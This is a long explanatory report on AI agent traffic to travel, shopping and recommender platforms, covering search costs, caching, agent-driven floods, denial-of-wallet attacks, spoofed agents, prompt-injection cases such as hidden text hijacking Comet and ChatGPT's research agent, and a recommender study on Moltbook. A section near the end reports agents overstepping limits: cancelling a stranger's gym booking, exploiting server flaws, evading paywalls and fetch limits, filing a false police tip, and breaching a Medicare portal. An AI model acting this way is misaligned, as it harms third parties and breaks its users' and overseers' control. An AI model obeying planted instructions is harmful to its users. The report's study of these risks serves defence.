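| Sales growing faster than searches | Accelya, early 2026 | Measured by a vendor on its own platform |
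| 200,000 | PhocusWire, 2025 | Forecast, not reached in 2025 |
| 2 million | Burke, 2026 | Speculation about 2030 |

### The man who wanted one ticket

The best-known example of an honest agent searching without restraint comes from Kiruba Shankar, the founder of an insurance-technology company. Skift's *The High Cost of Infinite Search* (June 2026) reports that Shankar asked Claude Code to find a single ticket on the Etihad Airways website, and it pulled 881,076 fare options. These covered every date in a month-long range, every stopover and every combination across four routes. Shankar, who had posted about the search on LinkedIn, described himself to Skift as "just a user who outsourced a job to AI".

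Shankar's figure of 881,076 counts the fares returned, and one search can return hundreds. OAG's *Airline AI's Real Battle Moves Below the Interface* (2026) treats it as a count of searches, referring to "those 881,076 Etihad queries". If the trip was a return journey, a month of dates gives about 450 pairs of outbound and return dates, so four routes need about 4 × 450 = 1,800 searches, or roughly 490 fares per search. Separate searches for stopovers would raise the total. The real number of requests could therefore be in the low thousands, hundreds of times smaller than OAG's reading.

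A few thousand searches wouldn't trouble an airline that serves millions of people, but they are far more than the 10 to 20 that, according to Skift, can go into planning a trip. Shankar didn't set out to collect Etihad's prices, but the job as Skift describes it included no instruction about when to stop.

### What a sale costs in searches

Whether a high ratio matters depends on the price of a search:

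```
search cost per sale = cost per search × searches per booking
```

Filip Filipov, OAG's chief executive, told PhocusWire that the danger is spending $200 on searches to sell a $100 ticket. At 20,000 searches per booking, that would be one cent per search. His example was hypothetical, and real costs are probably much lower, since selling flights online would otherwise already be ruinous.

Suppose instead that a search costs a fiftieth of a cent:

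```
$0.0002 ×     200  =   $0.04
$0.0002 ×  20,000  =   $4
$0.0002 × 200,000  =  $40
```

The last result is close to a theoretical model that Skift described in its June newsletter, in which agents' searches cost $35 to $65 per booking and the seller's commission is $25 to $30. If each search costs a fiftieth of a cent, a seller with that commission would start losing money at between 125,000 and 150,000 searches per booking.

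Nobody outside these companies can say how realistic this is. Clagg complains that almost no one has published a comparison of what human and AI searches cost each party in the chain. An online agency may pay its suppliers for searches, an airline pays for its own computing, and the traveller pays nothing to search. Some sellers have begun to change this. United Airlines, for example, now penalises agencies that search far more than they book.

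### Slowdowns on record

There is less evidence of actual breakdowns than the forecasts might suggest. The most dramatic example is a recollection by Ann Cederhall, a travel-technology consultant, who told Semyvolos that KLM had to shut down its host system after look-to-book traffic sent it into a continuous loop. This happened 21 years ago, so the traffic came from ordinary online search and the programs of the time.

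More recently, Mat Orrego, who runs the travel-technology company Cornerstone, said in Travel Weekly's *NDC platform is working to optimize airfare searches* that the volume of queries sometimes slows airlines' systems. Orrego didn't name an airline or a date, and the article attributes the load to metasearch bots, online agencies and AI tools combined. Clagg writes that older booking engines fail when AI agents send requests at machine speed, but doesn't give an example either.

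Outside travel, Montti (2026), in *AI Bots Keep Overloading Servers. Should Website Owners Keep Paying?*, describes a 300% surge in automated traffic that is straining websites. Crawlers are more likely than users' agents to be the cause, because they send far more requests and because the agents' rapid growth in the autumn came after Montti's article. The difference affects the remedy, since an agent may be acting for a buyer.

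### How much caching can absorb

Engineers have a good reply, which Clagg reports and largely accepts. A well-designed agent would compare 10,000 options in its own memory, for a fraction of a cent, and ask the airline only about the best five. On this view, a huge look-to-book ratio is a design failure. But Clagg doubts that the companies able to redesign the search have a commercial reason to do so, since they can bill their customers for the inefficient version.

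Such an agent needs approximate prices that take little computation to serve, and several companies are building systems to supply them. Amadeus plans to compute the answers to likely queries in advance instead of pricing each one live. OAG describes the method as computing prices for common routes, dates and passenger combinations once, then refreshing them and serving them many times. In February 2026, Sabre launched a system that predicts for each query whether a stored fare is still valid or the system must check with the airline. According to Burke, Sabre claims that 95% of its stored results match live offers and that look-to-book ratios fell by up to 28%. Amadeus also filters out searches that an airline couldn't usefully answer, and one pilot airline reported that this removed more than 70% of irrelevant requests.

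These are the vendors' best results, and they are small compared with a tenfold rise. A 28% cut would reduce 200,000 searches per booking to 144,000. Even if all of those were irrelevant, a filter that removed 70% of irrelevant searches would leave 43,200, at least twice Burke's estimate for today.

Burke's preferred solution, which is to answer most searches with a stored price range, could save much more. Early in a search, a traveller mostly wants to know whether a trip costs $1,000 or $3,000, so a range that is several hours old will do. If 99% of 200,000 searches received such a range, only 2,000 would need a live price, a tenth of the 20,000 that a fully live system handles. At the prices in the example above, and if a stored answer cost a hundredth of a live one, the searches for each sale would cost about 80 cents instead of $4. The 99% is Burke's assumption, and OAG has been promoting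 this idea, but the arithmetic is sound. The same arithmetic is why IATA's white paper proposes measuring computing time and the number of full offers per order, as well as counting searches.

The 2019 IATA study warned that caches generate unproductive searches just to stay up to date, and recommended that only airlines keep them. Burke writes that metasearch sites, agencies, distribution systems and airlines now run separate caches that don't communicate, so an outdated price in one spreads to the next. A careful agent that finds at checkout that a price has changed may well start again, which adds to the load the cache was supposed to reduce.

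Burke also believes that neither Sabre's cache nor Amadeus's filter covers fares on airlines' own websites, where personalised pricing is most common. Shankar's agent went to this kind of site. An agent can reduce the load by using stored prices only if it knows where to find them, and an agent that operates an ordinary website can't choose to use them.

A harder problem is that filters may block honest agents along with malicious ones. Accelya's chief product officer, Gianni Cataldo, told Travel Weekly that the company's platform recognises "garbage requests" and does not answer them. Cataldo gave the example of a bot that asks for fares between two cities on a long series of departure dates, and took this to be an attempt to harvest the airline's data. An agent working for a traveller with flexible dates would send much the same requests.

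## How can agents be used to flood a service on purpose?

An attacker can overload a platform through the same mechanisms that overload it by accident, and can also choose the moment and the target. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines send traffic at once, so blocking any one of them achieves little. An attacker could run AI agents to send this traffic, or get other people's agents and fetching services to send it. If the platform itself uses a language model to search or recommend, an attacker could also send a modest number of requests that each take a lot of computation to answer.

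There appears to be no record of users' agents flooding a recommender platform on a large scale. Cloudflare (2026) blocked 14.4 trillion flood requests to websites in the third quarter of 2026. Its account of the quarter covers networks of hijacked devices and attack-for-hire services, but not AI agents. Such an account could miss agents that pass for ordinary browsers, but known agent traffic is also tiny by comparison. DataDome saw 58.2 million requests from agentic browsers in all of September, while the flood requests Cloudflare blocked averaged about 1.8 million a second, enough to reach that number in 32 seconds.

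### What a language model adds to a botnet

A botnet is a network of hijacked devices, such as cameras and home routers, that an attacker controls remotely. Attackers can easily rent botnets, so they would need a good reason to use agents instead. *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes for-hire services that offer subscriptions, free trials and control panels with the settings already filled in. It also reports that the network-security firm Netscout recorded more than 9.1 million DDoS attacks in the first half of 2026, nearly a quarter more than a year earlier.

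One reason attackers might use agents is that botnets are easy to recognise. Cloudflare found that nearly 70% of floods against websites came from botnets it already knew (MEA Tech Watch, *Cloudflare's Q3 2025 DDoS Threat Report*, 2025). About 20% more came from fake or automated browsers, or had suspicious technical features. An agent that operates a genuine browser might avoid those features. But a language model doesn't supply network addresses, so the attacker still needs machines to send requests from, and a defender may already have those machines on a list.

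A model could also make the traffic more varied than that of a simple script, which repeats itself. An agent can word each search differently, which gets around the cache, and move from results to product pages as a shopper would. It could also explore an unfamiliar site and work out which functions take the most computing power, such as a month-long fare calendar.

The use of AI agents to flood a service on purpose is still a prediction. In *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) design a defence against an adversary who controls AI agents and wants to overwhelm a service or copy its content. They assume such an attacker and don't report a real case. Their evidence is for the individual abilities. They cite work in which AI models imitate users and solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep programs out.

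The main argument against this kind of attack is its price. A hijacked camera can repeat a request for almost nothing, while an agent needs a new model call for each step. Suppose a step costs a tenth of a cent, takes five seconds and sends one request that the server has to work on. The small service in the earlier queueing example had room for 34 more requests a second, and a flood on the scale of LinkedIn's feed traffic might be 20,000:

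```
small service:        34 a second  →      170 agents  →     $122 an hour
large platform:   20,000 a second  →  100,000 agents  →  $72,000 an hour
```

At these invented prices, agents could plausibly overwhelm a small shop, but they would be a needlessly expensive way to attack a large platform.

An attacker can avoid paying a model provider by running a less capable model locally. *BOSSAI*, a November 2026 investigation by the security company Acronis, describes a lone operator in Taiwan who used 12 agents against hundreds of organisations in eleven countries. The operator used commercial models to help build the infrastructure, but they repeatedly refused to look for weaknesses or exploit them. The operator then switched to local models modified not to refuse, which were less effective, short of computing power and prone to mistakes. Refusals would probably protect a platform less well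 against a flood than against break-ins like these, because each search in a flood looks harmless on its own.

Break-ins also give an attacker more for the same money than floods do. EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026) summarises a Reuters report on another lone operator, whose agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites, mostly online stores, from 25 September. Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) reports that researchers put the cost of the campaign at about $5,000. That is roughly $4 for each site tried. At a tenth of a cent per request, the same $5,000 would pay for five million flood requests, fewer than Cloudflare blocks in three seconds.

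It would be cheaper for an attacker to use a model only for planning and send the requests from a botnet. The closest real-world case may have worked this way. Akamai's *大規模快搶快跑* (2026), a Chinese-language post on threats to online commerce, describes DDoS attacks on shops' APIs by 313Team, a pro-Iranian hacktivist group. The group combined browser impersonation with an AI-assisted botnet descended from Mirai, a family of malware that hijacks devices. The term "AI-assisted" is vague and doesn't establish that agents sent any of the traffic.

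### Making somebody else's software send the traffic

An attacker can flood a service by getting another party's software to send the requests. The attacker then doesn't pay for the model or the machines, and doesn't appear in the victim's logs. ChatGPT's page fetcher made this possible for a time in January 2025. Security researcher Benjamin Flesch found that one of ChatGPT's interfaces accepted a list of web links and sent a separate request for each from OpenAI's servers in Microsoft's cloud. The software didn't limit the length of the list or check whether many of the links led to the same place, so one message could direct thousands of simultaneous requests at an unrelated site. The AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT Crawler Reflective DDOS Vulnerability* (2025) preserves the text of Flesch's advisory.

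Accounts differ on how many requests the flaw can trigger. Flesch's published demonstration set off 50. Thomas Claburn, writing in The Register, gave a range of 20 to 5,000 or more for each message, and said this might or might not be enough to bring down a given site. Dataconomy's *Can ChatGPT be used for DDoS attacks* (2025) cites up to 5,000 requests per second. A service with room for 34 extra requests a second would clear a burst of 50 in about a second and a half, but would need almost two and a half minutes to clear 5,000.

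Flesch rated the flaw 8.6 out of 10 on the standard severity scale and tried to report it through at least nine channels. OpenAI's security team didn't respond, and its privacy and support addresses sent AI-written replies pointing to an FAQ. Microsoft's online form returned "case closed". By 10 January neither company had acknowledged the problem. CyberScoop's *‘Severe’ bug in ChatGPT’s API could be used to DDoS websites* reports that OpenAI disabled the interface after news outlets covered the flaw, and that Flesch's demonstration then stopped working. There appears to be no record of an attack that used the flaw.

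This was an ordinary programming mistake, and an attacker could exploit it without manipulating a language model. Any company that fetches pages for millions of people could make a similar one. The requests came from OpenAI's real servers under the name ChatGPT-User, so blocking that name would stop the flood but also turn away people whose questions had led ChatGPT to the site.

Prompt injection could have a similar effect by making an agent keep sending requests. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) built a small city-guide website, planted instructions in its comments and images, and gave four agents innocent tasks such as summarising a page. In one test, text in an image gave OpenOperator, an agent with a remote browser, a reason to keep reloading the page. The agent did so for several minutes and then crashed.

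This experiment mainly harmed the agent's user, whose task never finished. A single agent that reloads a page every five seconds adds only 0.2 requests a second. Flooding our small service would again take about 170 agents caught in the loop at once. If each one crashed after five minutes, 34 new agents would have to arrive every minute, or about 49,000 a day. The average site in Microsoft Clarity's study received less than one agent session a day. A popular marketplace might get enough agents, but its owner could remove the planted text.

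A more harmful version would use text on one site to send agents to flood another. Shapira and colleagues demonstrated part of this with a planted comment that led OpenAI's Operator from their site to the BBC's. They tested the redirection and the reload loop separately, on different agents, so flooding a third party's site this way remains a prediction. The models they tested are also old, and developers have since trained newer ones to resist planted instructions. Shapira and colleagues recommend limiting the number of steps per task, which would end the reloading even if a model followed the planted instructions.

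### Exhausting a platform's own language-model budget

The volume of requests matters much less when the platform runs a language model for every visitor. A shop whose assistant searches the catalogue and discusses the results pays for all the text the model reads and writes. In an attack that security researchers call denial of wallet, someone can cheaply run up that bill without sending enough traffic to slow the servers.

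Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, explain why the cost of a long session can grow so quickly. An assistant usually rereads the conversation so far, including everything its tools have returned, each time it takes a step. If it starts with P tokens (the pieces of text by which providers charge) and each step adds T more, then the total it reads over N steps is

```
N × P  +  N(N − 1)/2 × T
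```

Suppose P is 1,000 and T is 2,000. Ten steps then use 100,000 tokens and twenty use 400,000, four times as many, even if nobody is attacking. An attacker tries to make the session longer, the added text larger, or both.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in 243 runs with models from six families. The simulated attacker controlled the output of one of the agent's outside tools and returned padded results that encouraged further calls. The most expensive normal session cost $0.025 at list prices. Of 69 attack sessions with known prices, 51 cost more than $0.10, and the most expensive cost $3.40.

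These figures allow a rough comparison of what each side spends. Suppose an attacker starts 100,000 sessions. A simple script might do this for $1 in all. Agents that take ten steps per session, at a tenth of a cent each, would cost $1,000. The platform's bill depends on what the sessions make it do:

| Work per session | Cost per session | Platform's bill for 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary search, no language model | $0.0002 | $20 |
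| Assistant, most expensive normal session | $0.025 | $2,500 |
| Assistant, level that most attack sessions exceeded | $0.10 | $10,000 |
| Assistant, worst attack session | $3.40 | $340,000 |

If an ordinary search costs the platform a fiftieth of a cent, the invented figure used earlier for fares, an attacker who uses agents spends 50 times as much as the platform. But when the platform answers with a language model, even normal sessions cost it more than they cost the attacker.

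An attacker who can only type into a shop's chat box probably couldn't achieve the result in the last row. In the experiment, the attacker controlled a tool, which would correspond to a compromised supplier of product data. But sessions that cost $0.10 each are enough to cause trouble. If a platform limits its assistant's spending to $5,000 a day, 50,000 of these sessions would use it up. Spread over a day, that is 0.6 sessions a second, which would hardly be noticeable even in the traffic of our small service.

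Other laboratory work supports the idea that a low request rate can be enough. *ThinkTrap* (2025) describes an attack that stays within a language-model service's rate limits but uses prompts that cause extremely long answers. The attack drew such answers from commercial services, according to Zhang and colleagues, but the researchers demonstrated the slowdown for other users only on their own server. In *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026), malicious tools raised an agent's cost per query by up to 658 times. The agent still completed its task correctly, so checking its final answer would not have revealed the attack. That test ran in an emulator with prepared tool responses, and real systems may behave differently, according to the paper.

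Evidence from the field is limited. Akamai lists "AI token free-riding", in which outsiders use up computing that a retailer pays for, among the current threats to online shops, but its summary doesn't give the number of cases or the amount of money lost. The name suggests that some of these people want free use of a model and don't care whether the shop stays online. There appears to be no recorded case of someone shutting down a platform's recommendations by exhausting its language-model budget.

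A platform has more control here than it has over a botnet, because it decides how much its own assistant reads and writes. Deleting earlier parts of the conversation saves money but makes the service much worse. When Zhang and colleagues tried this on 12 tasks that depended on earlier steps, the agent completed only two with each of two model providers. When they compressed the history instead, it completed 10 with one provider and 11 with the other. Limits on prompt size, growth, repeated calls and total spending stopped all 41 attacks they replayed.

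A spending limit for the whole platform is riskier than a limit for each session. An attacker who uses up a shared daily allowance by noon disables the assistant for every customer until midnight. Without a shared limit, the assistant stays available, but the platform pays for the attacker's requests. Limits per session or per account avoid this trade-off only as long as the attacker can't keep opening new sessions or accounts. Kumar and colleagues point out that if a platform uses a language model to judge whether visitors have passed a test, attackers can try to make that model do excessive work too.

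## Who sends malicious agent traffic, and what does it do?

When a platform finds harmful requests under an AI agent's name, it has to work out who caused them. Someone may have used the name falsely, with no agent involved. If the agent is genuine, its user may be dishonest, someone else may have taken control of it, or it may have gone further than its user wanted. These four cases can leave similar entries in a server's log, although a different party is to blame in each.

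### Ordinary bots that borrow an agent's name

In one week of October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer AI agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and returned an error. Pogorelec reports that the visits came from a credential stuffing operation, in which thieves try stolen usernames and passwords in bulk, and that the agent itself was not involved.

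These visits came to about one and a half times all the genuine agent visits that the security firm Cequence counted across five industries that week, which puts the genuine total at around 276,000. Even if all the genuine visits had gone to this one marketplace, at least 60% of the visits there under agents' names would have been fake. An alarm that watches only for floods would have missed them, because they arrived at only about 0.7 a second. Their pattern was easier to spot, because a shopper's agent looks at a product now and then. Every attempt failed, so the case is evidence of a disguise but not of a successful theft.

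A malicious bot can easily pose as an AI agent. Every web request normally includes a user-agent string, a line of text that names the program sending it, and whoever writes the program can put any name there. TechRadar's *Major AI agents are being spoofed* summarises research by another security firm, Radware, on why bots now benefit from using AI agents' names. Security teams used to assume that good bots only read pages, as a search engine's crawler does, so a site could refuse their POST requests, which submit data such as a password or an order. But an agent that books hotels needs to send POST requests. If a site accepts them from ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, it also accepts them from any bot that passes for one of these. Each company also has its own way of letting sites confirm that an agent is real, so an impostor can imitate whichever agent is hardest to verify.

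TechIntelPro's *DataDome report finds most organizations flying blind as agentic traffic surges* (2026) gives DataDome's counts of 16.4 million fake requests under the name Meta-ExternalAgent and 7.9 million under ChatGPT-User. DataDome recorded 7.9 billion AI agent requests in January and February 2026. If all these counts cover the same two months, fakes under the two most copied names equalled only 0.3% of the total. Meta-ExternalAgent, the most copied name, belongs to a crawler that nobody uses to shop. DataDome can count only the fakes it catches, but its figures suggest that the October marketplace was an unusually bad case.

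Some bots pose as people who use AI tools. DataDome's *Double Agents* (2026) describes nearly 600,000 bot requests in January 2025 that seemed to come from people who had followed a link in ChatGPT. The bots had falsified the field that records which page a visitor came from.

Attackers have little need to impersonate AI agents, because other disguises work at least as well. Cequence (2026) calls residential proxies the "workhorse" of the attacks it sees every day. These services route traffic through ordinary households' internet connections, so requests appear to come from home IP addresses, and an attacker can rent millions of them.

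The people who run a bot that imitates another company's agent are responsible for what the bot does. The company can make its real agent easier to verify, for example by signing its requests. The company's customers can do nothing about the imitation, and they lose access if the site blocks the agent's name.

### Genuine agents with dishonest users

DataDome's clearest example of a real agent being misused is a Comet browser that submitted a financial-services site's sign-up form every few seconds for minutes in a single session. DataDome concludes that somebody was probably registering fake accounts for later abuse and had chosen a slow, steady pace to avoid notice. The fake accounts are plausible, but the deliberate pacing is less so, because an agent that needs several seconds to read a page and choose its next step would keep that pace anyway. An honest user's agent stuck on a faulty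 form might also press the same button for minutes. The site could check whether each attempt used a different person's details, but DataDome doesn't mention this.

Besides committing fraud at the checkout, somebody who controls many fake accounts can mount a Sybil attack or distort recommendations. A language model makes these accounts easier to create because it can fill in an unfamiliar form without a script written for that site. The lone operator whom Acronis investigated also belongs in this category, and had moved to local models, so no AI company could have ended the campaign by closing an account.

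In three other cases, DataDome believes attackers gave a well-known company's software a link containing attack code so that the software would try it on someone else's site. The targets were an electronics shop, a tourism site and a financial news portal. The requests came from the real network addresses of Perplexity, Meta and OpenAI, and DataDome doesn't report that any of them revealed a weakness. Meta-ExternalAgent and GPTBot are crawlers, which can pick up a planted link without instructions from any user. Only the Perplexity case looks like a user's agent following a dishonest user's instructions.

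Such a request reaches the platform with the right name and the right address. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) points out that an AI agent that browses quickly and completes a checkout may be a shopper's assistant or a fraud operation, since both behave the same way. In the report, the rates of harmless and malicious automation were only half a percent apart. PPC Land centres its account on this figure and says the data cover more than a quadrillion interactions in 2025. The figure compares how common the two kinds of automation are, not how alike they look, and HUMAN could calculate it only after sorting one from the other.

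*Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, a summary of the same HUMAN report, reports that attempts to take over accounts fell by more than 30% in a year, while attacks after login increased fourfold. Among the attacks after login, those from accounts created by an agent rose by 89%. This would fit a move from breaking into other people's accounts to opening new ones. But the summary switches between "bot" and "agent", so the 89% may include accounts created by simple scripts.

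The dishonest user is responsible here, but the platform may know that person only by a false name. The company that provides the agent often knows more, including what the user told the agent to do and perhaps whose card pays for it.

### Honest users whose agents somebody else controls

Attackers can take over an agent through prompt injection. Anthropic's help pages for Claude in Chrome, which lets Claude operate a person's own browser, describe a to-do list containing instructions in invisible text for Claude to fetch the user's bank statements and share them in the document. Anthropic screens what Claude reads and checks each action before it runs. If either check finds a risk, the system blocks the action or pauses it for the user's approval. Anthropic still warns that "the risk is not zero".

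The OECD's public list of AI incidents includes two examples of hidden instructions making a user's agent leak data. OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025) reports that researchers at Radware found that hidden text in an email could make ChatGPT's research agent send out Gmail data without any action by the user. OpenAI fixed the flaw after the researchers disclosed it. In OECD's *Agent AI Causes Data Breach by Leaking Sensitive User Information* (2026), hidden instructions made Comet leak a one-time password, the short code that many sites require as a second proof of identity. Both entries are brief AI-written summaries, which are good evidence that such attacks can work but poor evidence of how often criminals use them.

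A platform is unlikely to notice that an agent is following planted text. An agentic browser on the user's own device works inside a session that the user opened with the correct password, from their usual IP address. If the planted text was on another site, the request contains no sign of it.

An attacker can also steal the agent's access token, a string of characters that a program sends with each request in place of a password. The server treats any request with that token as coming from the agent, so the thief doesn't need an AI model. In *Lessons from Moltbook*, Tran (2026) describes a single mistake that exposed many tokens on Moltbook, a forum similar to Reddit but meant only for AI agents. The security firm Wiz reported that it could reach about 1.5 million tokens in the forum's database. With a valid token, an attacker could have read an agent's data, edited or deleted its posts,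 and planted instructions for it. The database also exposed private messages and almost 35,000 owners' email addresses, which would help a fraudster write a convincing message. Moltbook has since fixed the flaw, and Tran doesn't describe any theft that used it.

The 1.5 million accounts belonged to only 17,000 people, an average of about 88 each, so the exposure affected far fewer people than accounts. But on a forum where accounts vote on posts, anyone with 88 accounts could already carry out a Sybil attack.

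Prompt injection was common on Moltbook too. An assessment of its first 72 hours found 506 attempts, and researchers traced most of those they saw to one actor. Some attempts could get an agent to upvote posts or follow accounts. Agents on the forum read each other's posts, so an agent that obeys a planted instruction may pass it on to others. The damage can also spread beyond the forum, because many of these agents had access to their owners' email and calendars. They ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that turns a language model into a personal assistant. Tran adds that researchers found malware in hundreds of OpenClaw add-ons, including some that collect keys and saved passwords.

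Moltbook is not a shop, but a shop that issues tokens to agents could leak them in the same way. The shop would then share the blame with whoever used the leaked tokens. The person who plants the text in a prompt injection attack is primarily to blame for it, but the agent's maker decides how well the agent resists and the user decides how much it can access.

### Agents that go further than their users asked

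Agent traffic sometimes does harm that nobody involved intended. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* describes how an Australian man named Andrew asked his agent, which ran on OpenClaw with Claude as its model, to book a popular gym class. The agent discovered that the gym's software would accept bookings months further ahead than the rules allowed. Andrew, who was fourth on a waitlist, then asked whether it could move him to the top. It replied that it had already cancelled the first person's place as a test, and that Andrew was now third.

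He told the agent to undo the cancellation, but it couldn't, so the stranger would have to rejoin at the back of the waitlist. The software checked whose account was involved when people made a booking or joined a waitlist, but not when they cancelled.

People disagree about who was at fault. Florian Roth, a security researcher, argued that Andrew had asked for something no legitimate feature could do. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) puts the request before the cancellation, which fits Roth's view. But the Australian broadcaster ABC, which first reported the story, says the agent cancelled the booking before Andrew asked for anything. If that is right, Roth's argument is much weaker. ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber-security agency, links the case to specification gaming, in which an agent reaches its goal through a loophole that conflicts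 with what its user intended.

The law doesn't settle the question either. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, told the ABC that software can't be liable because it isn't a legal person. He said those who might be liable include the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model, and the operator of the vulnerable booking system. Liability would depend largely on what the user had authorised and which risks were reasonably foreseeable.

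AI companies have found similar behaviour in their own agents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts its cases into four categories:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
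- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages for it.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, adds that the server belonged to a university and one of the databases to a state agency that normally charges for queries. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal. It has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

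In the best-documented case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip on 18 July to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, suggesting that it might have information about one of them. Anthropic had told it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, after Anthropic told them about it. Nobody had forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic attributes most of its cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

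OpenAI's agent persisted similarly on 19 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and got the server to carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) confirms that the agent reached both public and non-public files. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), the prime minister said the agent was not believed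 to have accessed personal information.

Neither Anthropic's cases nor the Medicare breach happened on a recommender platform, and no member of the public had sent the agents. But these incidents show that an agent with a harmless task may treat a barrier as a problem to solve. On a shopping or media site, the barrier might be a purchase limit or a paywall. Agents are also likely to cause trouble with forms, since wrongly submitting one could place an order or publish a review. The site's owner may also learn of an incident late. The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip 81 days after it arrived, and OpenAI first wrote to the Australian agency 83 days after the breach. In both cases, the company that made the agent informed them.

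We can't tell from these incidents how often a shopper's agent would behave like this. Rijo notes that Anthropic published neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts it reviewed. OpenAI's agent lacked safeguards that customers' agents have, and few shoppers ask an agent to invent tasks on random pages. The Next Web mentions one count, by Britain's AI Security Institute, of 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs. That is high enough to worry about, but the rate in ordinary shopping may be very different. The gym case is closer to everyday use because it involved a real customer and an ordinary booking service, but it is a single case.

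### What to block, suspend, revoke or correct

Blocking an agent's name makes sense against an impostor if the platform blocks only the visits that fail a check of whether they come from that agent. If the marketplace had blocked every visit under the agent's name, it would have turned away real customers, and the thieves could have switched to another name the next day.

That check doesn't stop a dishonest user, because their agent passes it. The platform can instead suspend the user's accounts and report the activity to the agent's maker, which may be able to close the user's account there too. But if the platform mistakes the owner of a hijacked agent for a dishonest user, the owner could lose their order history and stored credit because of something an attacker did.

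A stolen token calls for a milder response. The platform cancels the token, which locks out the thief, and the owner reconnects the agent with a new one. A new token does little against prompt injection, because the attacker never needed the old one. The agent may read the same planted text and follow it again, so somebody has to remove the text or make the agent more resistant to it.

When an agent exceeds its authority, its maker has to correct it, because the same software serves many users. Suspending Andrew would have stopped one agent, but every other copy could still have found the same gap. Anthropic says it is changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely. Platforms and AI companies also need a reliable way to contact each other. OpenAI's email to the Australian agency went unnoticed for almost 36 hours, and Benjamin Flesch had similar trouble reporting the flaw in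 ChatGPT's page fetcher. Even with a corrected agent, the gym's software would have needed the missing check, because a customer with some programming skill could have cancelled a stranger's place without any AI.

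## How do agents distort what a platform recommends?

Agents can change what a platform recommends even to people who have never used an agent, because the recommender learns from everybody's behaviour. This can happen by accident, when agents click and buy. It can also be deliberate, when somebody uses fake accounts to push a product or writes a description or review to mislead the agents that read it.

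### What a recommender learns from its log

Collaborative filtering, the classic method, works from a large grid with a row for each user and a column for each item. A cell contains a 1 if that user bought that item. One version compares columns and treats two products as similar if the same people bought them. With 1s and 0s in the grid, the usual measure of similarity works out as

```
similarity(a, b) = buyers of both / √(buyers of a × buyers of b)
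```

Suppose 400 people bought a tent, 100 bought a sleeping mat and 40 bought both. The similarity between the two products is 40 / √(400 × 100) = 0.2, which may be high enough for the shop to show the mat to people who look at the tent. The formula gives an agent's purchase the same weight as a person's.

Other methods learn a list of numbers for each user and each item and recommend the items whose numbers best fit the user's. This works only if users have tastes that last long enough to learn.

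### Nine algorithms on a forum of agents

In *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, Li, Han and Zhang (2026) tested that assumption on Moltbook, the agents-only forum that had exposed its users' tokens. They used public records of about 2.4 million posts and 992,000 comments by 175,021 agents in 6,232 topic forums, from 27 January to 30 March 2026. They kept the 79,643 agents that posted or commented at least five times, which used an average of only 2.2 forums each.

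The records contain where each agent wrote but not what it read, so the researchers predicted forums rather than individual posts. They trained nine algorithms on the earlier weeks and used each one to predict which forums an agent would write in for the first time during the last week.

Recall@10 is the share of an agent's new forums that appear among the ten recommended, averaged over agents. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of a score that is 1 if the first correct forum is at the top of an agent's list, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. The study also counted the agents that got at least one correct forum and calculated a score that gives more credit for correct forums near the top.

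| Algorithm | How it ranks forums | Recall@10 | MRR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ItemKNN | Similarity between forums, from shared users | 2.36% | 0.0229 |
| LightGCN | Links in the network of agents and forums | 2.36% | 0.0203 |
| TopPopular | Most active forums first, the same for everyone | 2.32% | 0.0155 |
| SASRec | Order in which the agent used forums | 2.32% | 0.0223 |
| BPR-MF | Learned numbers for each agent and forum | 1.53% | 0.0088 |
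| UserKNN | Choices of similar agents | 1.52% | 0.0149 |
| HybridMF | Learned numbers plus the text of posts | 1.31% | 0.0091 |
| ContentBased | Similarity to what the agent has written | 0.56% | 0.0041 |
| Random | Chance | 0.00% | 0.0000 |

The top four methods are statistically tied on Recall@10, so none beat a plain list of popular forums on this measure. The low scores alone don't show that agents lack tastes, because LightGCN has scored about as low on humans. It found 3.2% of new forums when it could recommend 20, and its inventors had reported 3.3% for human book buyers on Amazon.

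The follow-up checks provide better evidence. A lack of data alone doesn't seem to explain BPR-MF's poor results. Even among agents with at least 100 posts and comments, it found 0.24% of the new forums, compared with 0.84% for ItemKNN. The agents' profile descriptions, such as "Crypto-native entity", were almost useless for predicting where they would write. A recommender for people normally gets worse as its training data age, because human tastes drift. On Moltbook, a four-week gap did no more damage than a one-week gap.

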